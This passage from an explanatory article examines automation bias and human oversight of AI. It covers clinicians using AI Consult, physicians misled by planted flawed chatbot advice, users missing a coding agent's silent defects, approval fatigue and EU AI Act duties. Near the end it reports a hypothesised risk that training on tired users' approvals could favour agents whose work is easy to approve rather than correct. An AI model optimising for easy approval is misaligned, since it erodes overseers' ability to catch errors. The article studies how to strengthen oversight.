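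The fall in first alerts suggests that clinicians made fewer of the kinds of error the model flags (a lower e₁ in the earlier algebra). Complacency would lower v₁, which would show in the errors the model misses. The physicians found no type of error that was more common with AI Consult, so a large drop in checking is unlikely, but the gains could still hide a smaller one. Penda could look for a smaller drop by hiding the display from trained clinicians on randomly chosen days and having physicians rate those visits too.

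#### What a green tick is worth

Physicians' ratings also show how informative the colours were. The next table includes visits by both groups of clinicians and uses the last colour that AI Consult displayed or would have displayed.

| Share of visits with an error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
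| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

A clinician could reasonably take some comfort from a green tick beside her diagnosis, but an identical tick beside her choice of tests carried no information, since about three in ten choices were wrong whatever the colour. A green tick was a good sign for treatment plans, but a third of the plans that had one still contained an error by the raters' standard. An interface could reserve the green tick for judgements that the model makes well, and elsewhere show only that the review has finished.

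#### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult again in 16 Penda clinics, this time following patients closely for two weeks. Treatment failures, such as persistent symptoms or a missed diagnosis, occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the software and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult, but the data are compatible with anything from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. A co-author told Michigan Public (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026) that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

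A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI Consult group as better. The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decision was unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 cases in which clinicians followed the advice completely, clinicians rejected some or all of it in at least 521. With red alerts, clinicians therefore erred mainly by underusing good advice. These figures don't measure whether they relied too much on green ticks.

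A good alert can also make someone look more closely. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public she had thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She listened, heard a whoosh, and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

### When the model gives wrong advice

AI Consult comments on a decision the clinician has already written down, whereas a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis may see its answer before settling on her own. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group's advice was free of errors, and the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other's. About 70 per cent consulted it, and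 the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders didn't know which group a physician belonged to.

The newsletter AI-Rx reports that physicians given flawed AI advice scored 14 percentage points lower than those given correct advice, who scored 84.9 per cent, and it presents the gap as harm from using AI. But both groups had AI advice, so the gap combines two effects. Physicians with flawed advice lost the help that correct advice would have given them, and some may also have abandoned good ideas of their own. If they would have scored 78 per cent alone, each effect would account for about half of the gap. A third group working without a chatbot would have separated the two effects.

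The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. It does show that a substantial effect can still occur after 20 hours of teaching, even among people who can choose whether to ask.

Researchers at the Wharton School, a US business school, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, which they have studied in experiments on reasoning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it with "cognitive dependence" and "cognitive debt" among several recent terms for what AI use may do to people's thinking. The behaviour resembles the commission errors in Skitka's experiment, and the new term alone doesn't show that the mechanism is different.

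The Penda and physician results are compatible. In Nairobi, the Penda clinicians made an initial decision and then used real advice that was usually sound. The physicians faced errors that researchers had planted, and often hadn't recorded a decision of their own first. Deciding first may have protected the Nairobi clinicians, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that it did.

### What the user can no longer know

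A writer can learn what a simple spell-checker does from one sentence. Penda's first automated checks, which were fixed reminders about some common conditions, were nearly as easy to describe. After Penda introduced them alongside other improvements, adherence to guidelines rose from about 40 per cent to over 90. But the reminders covered little of what a clinician sees in a day. AI Consult covers nearly all of it, and that breadth makes it more useful but also leaves users without a list of what it can't do.

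Its reliability is also hard to state as a number. Agweyu and colleagues caution that their results are specific to one version of the model. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy, and it set the thresholds for red and yellow by rewording the model's instructions. After either kind of change, a clinician may trust the tool more or less than she should without knowing that anything has changed.

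Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a language model's errors often come in the same confident, grammatical prose as its correct answers. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Both signs were more useful when it took a knowledgeable person some effort to produce them.

Checking is also more expensive. Looking at one spelling correction takes a second, but a page of analysis or a piece of code may have no single right answer to compare it with. Suppose that a task takes h minutes by hand, g minutes to delegate and c minutes to check properly. Delegating saves time only if

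g + c < h.

As c approaches h, the person can save time only by checking less. Whether she should do so depends on the stakes. If one result in ten contains an error that would take two hours to fix later, a check that always finds it is worth up to 12 minutes. If the error would take five minutes to fix, the check is worth up to 30 seconds.

### When the model does the work

A coding *agent* is software that plans and carries out a programming task by itself. The person only states what she wants and checks the result, which reverses the roles of the writer and her spell-checker. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how 36 people checked an agent's work.

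Each participant used an agent to write six short functions in the programming language Python. Two of the agent's solutions were correct. Two had an obvious defect, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect that the check didn't catch. The code had to pass the check before participants could move on, but the researchers had told them that the check covered only basic functionality and couldn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

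In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and refunds, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

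| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than they had to. A reminder to check the code could therefore have changed little, unless it also specified what to check. Many participants asked the agent to look for mistakes or reran an example, which took effort but couldn't expose the defect. This is closer to a lack of skill than to the lapses of attention in the flight simulations. People who described themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and self-described beginners fixed 17 per cent, though the groups had only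 seven and six people.

The experiment had no group that checked a human colleague's code or wrote the functions by hand, so it shows how often people miss an agent's defects but not whether using an agent made them worse at finding defects. Participants fixed 8 per cent of the defects in one task and 75 per cent in another. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and described being more willing to check if it mattered. Moray and Inagaki made the same defence, that neglecting to check can be sensible.

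#### What an interface can detect

Asking "Are you sure?" before someone approves a change would have been nearly useless here. Of the 43 silent defects that participants missed and rated, they put their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34. Their ratings were almost as high when they were wrong as when they were right, and seeing their results halfway through didn't significantly change this.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points out of 5 higher for the one they caught. The researchers learned little from comparing different people's ratings, as with ratings of trust. An interface might use the question to detect when someone has checked less than usual.

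Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer a good check takes. Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62 per cent, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it). Software that counts keystrokes may therefore rate someone who sends the agent repeated vague requests as busier than someone who is thinking about refunds. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would catch a defect.

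Visible failures seemed to make people more vigilant, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people had the second sequence, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, one success can undo most of the caution that a failure creates, and designers can't rely on an occasional visible error to keep people checking.

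Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 per cent in the second. They made additional checks about as often in the second half, but the checks were better. Between the halves, they had seen which of their first three solutions were wrong. This supports telling people what they missed, although practice with the tasks may also have helped.

### Does overseeing an agent wear out the overseer?

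Mitchell and colleagues argue that assistants built on language models do change the problem. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. They argue that an agent produces plans, intermediate results and requests for permission faster than anyone can read them. Most of the requests are harmless, so the user gets into the habit of approving them, which they call "approval fatigue". The agent also does the work that would have kept the user's knowledge fresh, so she becomes less able to recognise a bad request.

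Assistants built on language models may add a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever is short and confident, training would favour agents whose work is easy to approve, whether or not it is right. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but don't show that it has happened.

Vigilance research supports the first part of the argument. The claim that ability fades has weaker support, since the colonoscopy studies didn't establish that experts lose a skill they already had. In the Python experiment, people with more experience with AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. This is only weak evidence against skill loss, because the sample was small and the people who use agents most may have started with more skill.

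Users might learn to oversee agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they unfold. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but not that people can't learn it. The improvement in the second half of the Python experiment suggests that they can when someone promptly shows them their misses, which seldom happens in ordinary work.

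Several of the remedies they propose are familiar, such as planting known errors, recording a decision before seeing the agent's, and regularly working without the agent. Others change how agents ask for approval. An agent could finish a whole unit of work and show all the changes together, while still stopping before any step with serious consequences. If an agent now asks for permission 200 times a day and the user spends five seconds on each request, she spends about 17 minutes in total. With four reviews a day, she could spend about four minutes on each in the same total time, which might be long enough to test a charge and a refund. Automatic checks could handle whatever needs no judgement.

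They also suggest watching for reviewers whose approvals get faster while their approval rate stays the same. The times in the Python experiment lend this some support, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, reviewers who know that their employer tracks their review times can leave the window open while they do something else.

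#### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these concerns into legal duties. According to Gaube and colleagues, Article 14 requires people to oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave. Overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, remain vigilant to automation bias and overreliance, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and intervene, according to Mitchell and colleagues. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

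An organisation could try to meet the duty on automation bias by telling staff about the bias, but warnings alone have achieved little in experiments. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. For people overseeing a coding agent, those means would include time to test the code and a list of requirements that the automatic check doesn't cover.
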